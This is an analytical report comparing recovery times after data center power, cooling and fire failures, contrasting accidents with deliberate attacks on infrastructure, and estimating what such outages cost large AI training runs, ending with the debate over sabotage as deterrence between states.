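| Equinix, Singapore, 2023 | Wrong valve signal | Unknown | Unknown | 13 h 53 min (banks) | Unknown | None reported | None reported |
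| NIRS, Daejeon, 2025 | Battery fire | 6½ to 10 h | 15 days in one dusty room | 19 to 25 days | About 10 weeks | Equipment of up to 96 systems | 858 terabytes |
| AWS, Gulf, 2026 | Drone strikes | Minutes in one UAE zone | Over 8 months | Unknown | Unfinished | Extensive, but no count | Data held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain |
| AWS, Virginia, 2026 | Chiller failure, cause unknown | Unknown | Over 21 h 30 min | Under 28 h | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
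| Google, Netherlands, 2026 | Voltage dip | 2 h 36 min | 4 h 41 min | 14 h 55 min | 1 h 8 min | None reported | None reported |
| Google, London, 2026 | Cable fault; generators didn't start | 7 min | 1 h 27 min | 6 h 8 min | 5 h 52 min | None reported | None reported |

### Services took several times as long as the plant

One way to compare the cases is to divide the time that services took to return by the time that the power or cooling took:

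restoration ratio = service restoration time ÷ plant restoration time

The durations Google published for its three outages give ratios of 4.4 for London in 2022 (18 h 23 min ÷ 4 h 8 min), 3.2 for the Netherlands (14 h 55 min ÷ 4 h 41 min), and 4.6 for London in 2026 (6 h 8 min ÷ 1 h 20 min).

These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Google measured the times from different starting points. In its 2022 report, Google Cloud counted both times from the shutdown, not from the first alert. For the Netherlands, the service outage began 15 minutes after the voltage dip, while the 4 h 41 min for cooling is counted from the dip itself. Both London times in Google Cloud (2026) start when the batteries ran out.

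The next table shows the ratios recalculated with both durations measured from the same starting point. It also includes Sydney, using the times from Microsoft's final review that DCD (Data Center Dynamics) published.

| Outage | Both clocks start at the first sign of trouble | Both clocks start when the servers go off |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2022 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Sydney, 2023 | 4.0 | 17.5 |
| Netherlands, 2026 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
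| London, 2026 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Sydney's ratio more than quadruples when counted from the shutdown, because the chillers were running again 38 minutes after staff began it. That count leaves out almost three hours in which the cooling had already failed. Counting from the first sign of trouble is fairer and brings the four outages' ratios much closer together, between 2.9 and 4.3.

The ratios also depend on which end point is used. If Sydney's cooling counts as restored only once the halls returned to normal temperatures, the ratio measured from the dip falls from 4.0 to 2.9. In the Netherlands, Google's 14 h 55 min runs from the first failure in one service to the recovery of another, so no single service was down that long by Google's figures. Timing each service from its own first failure and dividing by the same cooling time gives ratios of 1.4 for the shared storage, 2.0 for the private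 clouds and 3.0 for the rented servers.

The time between the repair of the plant and the return of most services is more useful here than the ratio of recovery time to repair time, because it doesn't depend on where the clock starts. It was 14 h 15 min in London in 2022, 10 h 28 min in Sydney, 10 h 29 min in the Netherlands and 4 h 48 min in London in 2026. Operators spent this time restarting machines and checking data, and there is no obvious reason why that work should take three times as long when the repair does.

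The Virginia incident provides a rough test. AWS needed about 21.5 hours to restore its cooling. Multiplying that by 2.9 to 4.3 gives a predicted service outage of 62 to 92 hours, while adding 4.8 to 14.3 hours gives 26 to 36. AWS closed the incident after just under 28 hours, which fits the addition much better. AWS had the advantage of restarting racks in phases while the cooling was still recovering, but the result suggests that each extra hour of plant repair adds roughly one hour to the outage, rather than three or four, provided the extra heat or delay doesn't break anything.

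That proviso excludes the hospitals, which lost their storage. As a result, their services took six weeks to return after about four and a half hours without effective cooling at Guy's, a ratio of more than 200. Coinbase is an exception in the other direction, since it resumed trading on other machines before AWS was halfway through repairing its cooling. Neither the ratio nor the subtraction is very informative for a customer that can move its work to another building.

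### Hours, months or never

Where the equipment survived, most services were back within 6 to 28 hours and nearly everything within two days. The CME outage of November 2025 lasted 11 hours, according to Donnellan and colleagues' *Annual outage analysis*, which attributes the chiller failure to a procedural error during maintenance.

Recovery took weeks or months where equipment was destroyed, as at the London hospitals, in Daejeon and in the Gulf. Data was lost permanently where the only copy was destroyed, as with the files on G-Drive.

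Daejeon had all three outcomes, so the timescales describe particular machines and data better than they describe whole buildings.

The share of equipment destroyed is a poor predictor of recovery time. The heat physically damaged only 19% of the hospitals' affected servers, but the loss of shared storage delayed systems whose own servers still worked. In Sydney, the compute machines came back the same day, but a few broken storage parts extended the recovery to more than four days. Estimates of recovery time should therefore consider the state of the storage first, then the number of servers.

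Intact equipment doesn't guarantee a quick recovery either. Kakao took more than five days to recover in 2022, although its servers had only lost power. In 2025, ransomware encrypted core systems at the retailer Marks & Spencer, which stopped its online sales for 46 days, according to Donnellan and colleagues. The short recoveries in the table all followed faults, after which operators could trust the software and data once they had run the usual checks.

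The recovery times for Sydney and Kakao also fall between two days and two weeks, a range with almost no other cases in the table. The scarcity may be partly chance, since the table has so few cases overall. A fault that ruined a modest amount of storage in a data center with plenty of spares could plausibly take a week to repair.

### Most outages are milder

The newest survey figures come from the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran online in April and May 2026, and 801 data center owners and operators answered at least one question. Of the 715 who answered the outage question, 47% said their organization had suffered an impactful outage in the past three years, down from 50% in 2025 and 74% in 2020.

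Only 10% of respondents who had an outage rated their worst one serious or severe, about 5% of all respondents. Uptime defines a serious outage as one that disrupts services or operations, with some financial loss, compliance breaches, damage to reputation and possibly safety concerns. A severe outage brings large financial losses and possibly safety issues. The scale measures the harm an outage causes, not how long it lasts or how many machines break, so a short failure at a stock exchange could rank above a week-long one at a little-used archive.

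The 47% is a share of organizations, so it isn't the chance that a given data center will fail. If each site independently had a 20% chance of an impactful outage in three years, an organization with five sites would have a 67% chance of reporting at least one. Donnellan and colleagues note that larger, newer and better-run data centers make up more of the sample each year, so the falling trend could appear even if no individual site became more reliable.

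The questions about causes and costs had far fewer answers:

- Power was the primary cause of the most recent impactful outage for 56% of 85 respondents, up from 45% of 96 the year before. Even if both were random samples, each figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the rise could be chance. Donnellan and colleagues themselves regard the 2025 figure as unusually low.
- The most damaging outage cost at least $100,000 for 71% of 77 respondents, up from 57% in 2025. The question covered only outages that respondents had rated significant or worse. Haranas attributes the 57% to Uptime's 2026 survey, but it comes from the one before.

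Uptime also keeps a database of outages that reach the news or other public sources. It recorded 122 in 2025, of which 55% were over within 12 hours. Only one of the ten cases in the comparison table, the London power failure of 2026, is certain to have ended that quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the database also covers outages caused by software errors, cut cables and ransomware. Only three of the ten major outages from 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list began with a fire or a cooling failure.

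These figures barely cover AI data centers. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025*, 11% of respondents reported an outage that affected the training or running of AI models. That isn't a failure rate either, since many operators presumably had no such work to interrupt.

### Have fires and power failures doubled?

DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* draws on the Energy Incident Register, an independent public list of incidents compiled from open sources. ServerNews' Russian-language report *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) gives the register's counts as 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025, and 19 in 2026 by mid-October. The register then held 93 incidents from 26 countries, dating back to 2010. Of these, 52 were fires or other heat-related events, including 18 that the register classed as major.

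Soon afterwards the total grew to 174, but the number from 2024 or later rose only from 47 to 50. Nearly all the additions were therefore older incidents that the register had previously missed. This changes the long-term trend considerably:

| Version of the register | Incidents a year, 2010–2023 | Incidents a year, 2024 to mid-October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 93 incidents | 3.3 | 17 | Fivefold |
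| Revised, 174 incidents | 8.9 | 18 | Twofold |

The increase from 8 incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025 probably still holds after the revision, since the register added so few recent cases. But 12 more incidents worldwide could result from more data centers, closer press attention or chance, as well as less reliable equipment.

The register is also a weak guide to causes and damage. In 53 of the original 93 incidents, the public sources didn't identify the equipment that failed. Among the rest, the most common failures were in batteries and UPS systems (22 incidents) and backup generators (15). The register publishes some entries from first reports and rechecks them as more sources appear. It also makes its own damage estimates, as in the Energy Incident Register's *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), an entry about an incident outside a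 data center. Its cost figures may therefore be estimates rather than losses that an owner has confirmed.

### Successful backups leave little trace

When backup equipment works, customers notice nothing and the operator has no outage to explain. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to drop off the grid, cutting demand by 1,500 megawatts, according to Power Magazine. In 2026, another fault in Virginia led data centers drawing more than 3,000 megawatts to switch to backup power. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the resulting fluctuations were detectable as far away as Illinois and took nearly ten minutes to settle. Both events became public because the sudden fall in demand disturbed the grid, so a smaller switch to backup power would probably have gone unreported.

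Uptime has better evidence of such near misses, but most of it is confidential because its members share details of incidents under a nondisclosure agreement. Most of the incidents they record never lead to an outage, and Donnellan and colleagues leave these out of their published analysis. They rate the accuracy of the confidential database as good or very good, their surveys as fair to good, and public reports as poor.

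Small outages are hard to find too, so the public record makes outages look longer than they typically are. In an invented example, 90 outages last 2 hours each and 10 last 20 hours each, for an average of 3.8 hours. If operators or journalists report one in ten of the short outages but nine in ten of the long ones, the public record contains nine of each and the average rises to 11 hours. Uptime strengthens this bias in its own database by removing outages with negligible effects, because it can't easily verify them.

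Some serious failures are missing as well. Donnellan and colleagues note that a major fire in a data center still being commissioned might never enter their database, because the center has no users to notice the fire. They also expect better coverage of countries with an open, well-developed press. A company that runs a data center only for its own staff has little reason to publicize its failures.

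Operators decide how much to reveal, even about well-known outages. Google accounts for three of the four outages with calculated ratios because it publishes detailed timelines, not because its data centers are known to fail more often. AWS and Equinix left out the figures needed to calculate a precise ratio. The hospital trust and the South Korean government, both public bodies, were the only operators to say how many of their servers or systems were damaged.

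Some equipment may therefore have broken in the incidents marked "none reported". A cloud provider could replace a hundred disks from its own stock without mentioning it, and customers with other copies of their data would never know. The loss of a hall's entire storage would be much harder to hide, because customers who depended on it would still have been without it weeks later.

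## How a deliberate attack would differ from an accident

Outside the Gulf, nobody was working against the people who repaired these data centers, so the recovery times may underestimate how long recovery from an attack would take. There are also good reasons to think they overestimate it, and a third view is that nobody can tell which without first describing the attacker.

### Reasons to expect worse

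An attacker can wait until a data center is vulnerable, whereas accidental faults happen at random. Suppose contractors leave a data center without spare cooling for two weeks a year. A random fault has about a 4% chance of falling in those weeks, but an attacker who knows the schedule can time the attack for them. Some accidents have happened at such times. The Dutch data center had no spare cooling when the voltage dipped in July 2026, and the London building was running on one feed when a cable failed that October. An attacker could also strike at night, when fewer staff are on site. In Sydney, Microsoft had only three technicians there at night to reset thirteen chillers.

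An attacker can also hit several sites together and return after the repair, as Iran's forces did in the Gulf, or hinder the repair itself. Staff can usually trust their instruments after an ordinary fault, but after an attack on the controls they may have to check each sensor against a separate instrument before relying on it. If thirteen chillers had four sensors each and every check took 15 minutes, one technician would need 13 hours, whereas Microsoft had its chillers running again in three and a half hours after an accidental failure.

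Some features of the accidents count against this view. Microsoft has since changed the order in which technicians restart the Sydney chillers, so an attacker would now gain less by striking at night, when few staff are on site. Servers can also protect themselves whether the cooling fails by accident or is sabotaged. In Virginia they switched themselves off when they became too hot, and a false reading in the building's controls wouldn't normally prevent this because servers have their own temperature sensors. Stopping the cooling would therefore probably cause an outage but not ruin a hall full of machines. The main reason to doubt this is the storage array at St Thomas', where disks failed even though the room stayed within the equipment's temperature limit.

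### Reasons to expect milder

Most of the accidents became long outages only because several safeguards failed together. In the Netherlands, a backup power unit and the chiller controller failed while the spare cooling was out of use. In Singapore, both the cooling and the banks' backup sites failed. If an attacker caused only the initial fault, the other safeguards would usually work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that cooling restarts by itself after 990 of every 1,000 voltage dips, and that the other ten each cause a 12-hour outage. Outage time then averages about seven minutes per dip. Someone who could cause a dip and do nothing else would cause no outage 99 times out of 100. But the ten long outages are the ones operators write reports about.

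The false voltage reading in London kept the generators off only because of a coincidence, but an attacker who could falsify readings could keep them off without it. So the argument that attacks would be milder than accidents is convincing for attackers with little access, but much weaker for those who already control the equipment.

### Why the answer depends on the attacker

In the example of the 1,000 dips, an attacker who can cause only a dip causes an outage of seven minutes on average. One who can also prevent the restart causes a 12-hour outage every time, and one who can wreck the chillers causes an outage that lasts until they are replaced. The history of dips doesn't show which attacker to expect. The length of the outage also depends on the attacker's aims. A criminal who wants a ransom needs the victim to be able to recover after paying, while an army may want the outage to last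 as long as possible. On this view, accidents set neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attack would do.

That seems right for attacks in general, including the many that presumably fail, but too pessimistic once an analyst specifies the physical failure. In the four outages with the best timing data, most services returned between 4 h 48 min and 14 h 15 min after the power or cooling did. An attacker who stopped the same equipment could delay the restart but could hardly speed it up. The restart time after an accident is therefore a rough minimum for an attack that causes the same failure in a similar building, unless the operator has since become quicker at restarting.

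### Severity and likelihood

Even a perfect estimate of the length of an outage would leave most of the risk unknown:

expected outage per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes the failure × length of the outage

Accidents provide evidence mainly about how long an outage would last. Suppose it lasts two days. If attackers try once every ten years and have a one-in-twenty chance of success, the expected downtime is about 14 minutes a year. If they try every month and have an even chance, it is 12 days a year, about 1,200 times as much. The reports from London and Sydney don't show which estimate is closer, because the frequency of cable faults and lightning is unrelated to how many people want to or can attack a data center.

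### Ukraine, 2015: six hours and two months

Attacks on energy systems can help test the three views, because investigators have documented both the outages and the repairs. On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely, because the attackers had ruined devices that connected the control rooms to the substations.

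The attackers had advantages that no accident has. They hit all three companies within 30 minutes and took steps to interfere with the recovery, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency. They also put one company's call center out of action for three hours. (CISA's account relies mostly on interviews with the companies, because its team could not review the technical evidence independently.)

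Yet customers had power again about as soon as they might have after a serious accident. Repairing the controls took at least 240 times as long as the outage. Any comparison of the attack with an accident therefore has to specify whether recovery means restoring power or repairing the controls.

A data center that lost power for six hours would be down for longer than Ukraine's customers were without power. Lights come on as soon as someone closes a breaker, but servers have to restart and check their data. Restarting and checking took 4.8 to 14.3 hours after the accidents, so the whole outage would last about 11 to 20 hours.

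Operating with damaged controls would also take more staff. Keeping one extra technician on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time employees. If the damage had disabled the automatic restart of the chillers, every voltage dip in those two months could force technicians to rush to restart them by hand, as they did on the roofs in Sydney.

Six hours is not an upper limit either. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the attackers disrupted the companies without doing excessive damage to the grid. They may have been unable to do more or chosen not to.

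### Poland, 2025: an attack that looked like a contractor's mistake

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost their remote-control links but kept generating electricity, and security software blocked the attack on the plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, adds that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. That sounds milder than a senior minister's statement that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a "blackout" for almost 500,000 people. The minister's figure matches the number of customers the plant heats, so the danger may have been to heating rather than to the grid. As in Ukraine, the attackers permanently damaged some control devices,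 SecurityWeek reported.

In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that CERT Polska treated the event as a possible attack because it knew about the others.

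The plant's staff began restoring equipment at about 07:30, roughly half an hour after the trouble started. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and took steps to slow the recovery. The outage was still short, though CERT Polska doesn't give its length, and customers never lost heat or electricity.

The attack therefore had most of the features that should make an attack worse than an accident. It came at a bad time of year, during maintenance at the plant, and alongside attacks on many other sites, and the attackers hindered the repair. Customers still noticed nothing, because the staff reacted quickly and had backups of the controllers' programs. We don't know whether the attackers chose the day because of the maintenance. The maintenance may even have helped the plant if more engineers than usual were there.

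### Was Sydney an attack?

A Polish plant could mistake an attack for a contractor's error, so Microsoft might also have mistaken an attack for a fault. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer and consultant, raised this possibility in Control Global on 14 September 2023, two weeks after the Sydney outage and a week before Microsoft's final review.

Weiss calls the Sydney failure a "control system cyber incident". The term covers any electronic communication between systems, or between systems and people, that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not anyone intended harm. The Sydney failure qualifies because the pumps never got their run signal and customers lost service. But the definition is so broad that London's generator failure in 2026 would also qualify, and Weiss says a private database contains more than 17 million such incidents. The label alone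 is therefore little help in identifying the cause.

Weiss argues that the public account can't rule out an attack on Microsoft, but doesn't claim that one happened. According to Weiss, the sensors in chillers can't authenticate their readings. Microsoft planned to use better reporting of water temperatures to decide when to shut down servers, and Weiss asks how staff would know that those temperatures were correct. Weiss also points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had targeted infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021.

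Attacks have also looked like malfunctions. In June 2017, a Saudi petrochemical plant shut down, and the manufacturer found nothing wrong with the controllers. The plant restarted with malicious software still on one of its computers. According to Weiss, the software was found only when the plant shut down again in August.

Weiss then argues that five missing run signals during one voltage dip should be extraordinarily rare, because dips that get past a data center's backup power are rare and so are chiller failures. This reasoning works only if the failures are independent. If each chiller independently failed to restart after one dip in 100, all five would fail together once in 10 billion dips. But if a single software fault stopped all five under conditions that arise in one dip in 100, they would fail together that often.

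Microsoft's final review reported thirteen failed restarts at several data centers, which makes separate faults even less likely. The chillers almost certainly failed from a common cause. But flawed software and sabotage could each be that cause, so the number of failures isn't evidence of intent.

The main objection to Weiss is that a storm and a software fault explain the whole failure. Data Center Dynamics reported that about 30,000 people lost power in the storm. It also reported that Microsoft blamed software for the failed restarts and said it had fixed the problem. Google Cloud later reported a very similar failure in the Netherlands, so ordinary faults can produce this pattern without an attacker.

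The storm is good evidence against an attack carried out that evening. If such storms come on one evening in fifty, an attacker who picked an evening at random would have had a 2% chance of picking one with a storm. The storm is no evidence against earlier tampering, though, which might have stayed hidden until the next voltage dip. Microsoft hasn't explained publicly what was wrong with the software, so Weiss is right that the public account can't settle whether the failure was deliberate. An ordinary fault is still much more likely, because nobody has reported any sign of an intruder, and a power surge had tripped every chiller at another Microsoft data center six months earlier.

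Weiss is also right that an attacker could have caused the same outage, even if nobody did. This helps us judge how severe an attack could be but adds no evidence about how likely one is.

### Evidence that would settle it

Several kinds of evidence could separate a fault from an attack in a case like Sydney:

| Evidence | After an ordinary fault | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's voltage records | A dip at the moment the chillers stopped | Possibly no dip |
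| The chiller software, compared with the manufacturer's copy | No unexplained differences | Possibly altered code or settings |
| A test of an unaltered controller with a similar dip | It fails in the same way | It probably restarts normally |
| Remote-access records | Only known staff and contractors | Unexplained connections, or gaps in the records |
| Failures elsewhere at the same time | At sites that share the weather or the equipment | Possibly at sites that share only an owner or an industry |

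The controller test would be especially useful for Sydney because it doesn't depend on old records. If an unaltered controller repeatedly lost the run signal after a similar dip, there would be little reason to suspect an attack. Microsoft or the manufacturer may have done such a test before changing the software, but neither has published one.

Records from the day of a failure are easy to lose. At the smaller Polish plant, staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers destroyed other evidence. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router kept its log through a reset. They also used the mobile network operator's records, which the attackers had not erased. The investigation took more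 than three months, whereas Microsoft published its final review of the Sydney failure after three weeks. Three weeks may have been enough to diagnose a software fault, but it would have been a short time in which to rule out a careful intruder.

People can also mistake a fault for an attack. In 2011 a report alleged that a hacker using a Russian internet address had switched an Illinois water utility's control system on and off until a pump burned out. Weiss's blog was the first to reveal some of the allegations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs*. ICS-CERT (2011), the US government's response team for industrial control systems, examined a log file and could not confirm any intrusion, and federal investigators found no evidence for the allegations. Weiss could still be right about Sydney, but the Illinois case is a good reason to want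 more evidence than a suspicious malfunction before blaming an attacker.

### One outage, twelve outages, or two zones at once

Mistaking an attack for a fault can be harmful because the attacker may return and look for a way around the repair, which does not happen after an accident. In 2000, an insider attacked the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes numerous "anomalous faults" in the shire's new control system between late January and 23 April.

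To see how much repetition and coordination matter, imagine a region with three equal zones, A, B and C, each using 60% of its capacity. An attack puts each zone it hits out of service for two days. The attacker might strike zone A once, strike it every month for a year, or strike zones A and B together once.

| | Customer in zone A only | Customer with copies in A and B | Work too much for the remaining zones |
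|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A, once | 2 days down | No outage | None |
| Zone A, every month | 24 days down in a year | No outage if every switch works | None |
| Zones A and B together, once | 2 days down | 2 days down | 44% |

For the customer in zone A only, monthly attacks cause twelve times as much downtime, but the harm can increase by more than twelve times. Suppose a company's computers can do 10% more work than normally arrives. After a two-day outage, it has two days of work waiting and needs 20 days to catch up, so it finishes before the next attack. With only 5% to spare, it would need 40 days, so each new attack would arrive before it had caught up, and after a year it would be about a week behind. This problem wouldn't appear after a single accident, because the company would eventually catch up.

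The building might not fully recover between attacks either. Google expected its London data center to need four weeks to get both of its normal power feeds back. If attacks caused a two-day outage every 30 days, the building would have its normal supply for only about two days before the next outage.

The customer with copies in both zones should get through the monthly attacks, but has to switch zones successfully twelve times. If each switch has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all twelve work is 54%. Many customers would leave zone A after the second or third attack. That would cut their downtime, but the operator would lose their business.

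Simultaneous attacks do the most harm to customers who pay to keep a second copy of their systems in another zone. A customer with copies in zones A and B can keep running if the zones fail in different months, but not if they fail together. Simultaneous failures can also leave too little capacity. Two zones can carry all the work, but one zone alone would need 180% of its capacity, so 44% of the work would have to wait even if every program could move there.

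Repairs could also take longer. According to Google Cloud, equipment vendors helped staff at the London site reconfigure the generator controllers. If two damaged zones each needed the same specialists for the full two days, the second zone would be back after four days instead of two.

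## What the record implies for AI training clusters

The failures in London, Sydney and Virginia interrupted thousands of separate services, and customers with copies in another zone could often keep running there. A large AI training run, by contrast, is a single job in which thousands of chips each do part of the same calculation, exchange results, adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and start the next step together. If one chip fails, the others usually have to wait until the job restarts without it.

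The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. Faults are routine at this scale. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Newer clusters are larger, and if chips fail as often today, a run on 100,000 of them would have an interruption every half hour. Developers have to save often because of these faults, so they should rarely lose much finished work in an outage.

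A checkpoint is fairly easy to move. A model with a trillion weights might need a checkpoint of roughly 14 terabytes, which would take about three hours to copy at 10 gigabits per second. It is much harder to find thousands of idle chips elsewhere on a network fast enough for them to work in sync. A developer without a second cluster of that size has to wait for the repair.

The public may not notice a failure at a training cluster, because people use finished models that often run on other machines. But OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, both trains models and runs them for users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. After a failure at a site like that, the company might move chips from training to its products to keep them working, which would slow the training run even if the failure hadn't affected those chips.

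### What a 90-day run loses

The delay from an interruption has three parts:

delay = outage + work since the last checkpoint + time to restart the job

The estimates below assume a 90-day (2,160-hour) training run with no slack in its schedule and no other cluster to move to. They also assume that the outage stops every chip. The software saves a checkpoint every hour, so an interruption destroys half an hour of work on average, and the job takes two hours to restart once the machines are back. The 18-hour outage is about as long as Google's in London in 2022, and the 46-hour one matches the duration usually given for the Sydney outage.

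| What happens | Delay | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 18-hour outage | 20.5 hours | 0.9% (0.8% from the outage alone) |
| 46-hour outage | 48.5 hours | 2.2% (2.1% from the outage alone) |
| 5% of the chips lost for good, halfway through | 2.4 days | 2.6% |
| 5% of the chips lost for good, on the first day | 4.7 days | 5.3% |
| Site destroyed, one year to replace it | 365 days | 406% |

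The outage accounts for nearly all of the delay in the first two rows. Saving progress only once a day would raise the average loss of work to 12 hours and the total delay from the 18-hour outage to 32 hours, which is still only 1.5% of the run.

The last few machines to recover matter more to a training run than to most cloud customers, because a training job can't resume until it has enough chips and its storage. If a job in Sydney had needed the machines that came back last, more than four days after the voltage dip, it would have been delayed by about 5%.

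Permanent damage slows the run instead of stopping it. With 95% of the chips, the remaining work takes 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053 times as long, if the job can use all the surviving chips and speed falls in proportion. The damage may also be scattered across racks. If 5% of chips failed at random in racks of 72, only about 2.5% of the racks would have all their chips working. A job that needed complete racks would have to wait while technicians moved working parts between them. A job that needed only 64 working chips per rack could still use about 99% of the racks.

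Losing the checkpoints would be far worse than losing a few chips. Storage failed at St Thomas' hospital and slowed the recovery in Sydney. If a developer kept its checkpoints only in the affected hall and lost them on day 45 of a 90-day run, it would have to repeat those 45 days. A copy at another site costs little by comparison, so a careful developer should have one.

Abilene gives a sense of the scale of losing a whole site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the site cost $31.2 billion. Workers began clearing the land on 31 May 2024, and the site had reached its full planned 824 megawatts of computing power by July 2026. Construction therefore took up to 26 months, long enough for almost nine 90-day training runs. Rebuilding might be faster, because the land, the designs and perhaps the grid connection would still be there, but even a one-year rebuild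 would take as long as four runs. In practice, a developer would probably rent or divert chips at other sites long before then, so the delay would depend on how quickly it could get them.

### Four cooling failures in five weeks

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, had a cooling failure in its US-EAST-15A zone on 20 November 2026. According to the company's first status notice, posted at 21:36 UTC and reproduced in outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), CoreWeave had received reports of storage problems and had already switched off some computing equipment to reduce the heat. It was working with the company that runs the building to restore cooling. The notice did not include the cause, the temperature or the number of chips affected. CoreWeave declared the incident over after 17 hours 39 minutes, according to outages.live. A 90-day training run that needed the affected chips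 throughout the incident would have lost a little under 1% of its schedule.

The same site had failed twice in October. Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026) copies the notices, which begin at 21:32 UTC on 22 October, after the site had lost both utility feeds. Within about two and a half hours, the site was running on generators and its cooling was working. CoreWeave still waited for utility power before restarting its systems, and did not say whether the generators could have carried the full load. Utility power was back by 03:06 on 23 October, and most capacity by 21:05 that evening, almost 24 hours after the first notice.

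CoreWeave also reported that some racks had a "cooling related hardware issue" and needed servicing, including work on their coolant. It expected them back by the morning of Friday, 23 October, but they were still out of use that evening. The company restarted its air-cooled machines before its liquid-cooled ones, which had Nvidia's B200 chips.

On Friday evening CoreWeave wrote that it did not expect the power failure to happen again. Early on Sunday the cooling failed and more racks shut down. CoreWeave announced 83 minutes later that the cause was another loss of utility power. Most of the affected machines were back by 04:27 on Monday, and CoreWeave closed the incident on 3 November, more than 11 days after it began.

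The fourth failure came on 26 November, when liquid-cooled machines in one hall lost their cooling. A week later, outages.live still listed the incident as open, with cooling restored and power returning in batches. But the entry had not changed for seven days, so the machines may have been working by then.

All four failures would fit into one 90-day run. The first three lasted about 69 hours in total, counting until most capacity returned in October and until CoreWeave closed the incident of 20 November. Lost work and three restarts bring the delay to 76 hours, or 3.5% of the schedule. This worst case assumes that every failure affected the same customer's chips, but the failures probably did not hit the same machines. CoreWeave warned customers of "job interruptions" but didn't publish how many jobs stopped or how much work they lost.

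In early 2026, winter weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, Tom's Hardware reported. Only two buildings were running AI work at about that time, so "several" may include some that were still under construction. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* adds that the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, the site's developer. Neither outlet reported whether a training run stopped.

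### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government might threaten to cause an outage at a rival's data center to delay its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep the peace between states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from a bid for dominance because it expected rivals to disable its project before it was finished. The threatened measures escalate from spying and covert sabotage, to open cyberattacks on targets such as cooling and power, to military strikes on data centers.

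*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes the fullest case that states would interfere with a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. It argues that the only state with superintelligence might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. Rivals would therefore have a strong motive to interfere, whether or not anyone approved of deterrence as a doctrine. They would also have the means, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Protecting those buildings would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

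Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. It might push a rival toward less dangerous methods or force it to spend heavily on protection. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

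Critics doubt that sabotage would delay an AI project for long enough. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can go back to the last good version of a model. It adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author knew of, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a state can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training to other sites or spread it across many.

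Retaliation is the other main worry. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state might then rather risk a rival's superintelligence than provoke retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't see each other's progress reliably enough, so they may also misjudge when to act. As of July 2026, the United States had no clear strategy for deterring attacks on its AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that it commit to specific responses, such as sanctions.

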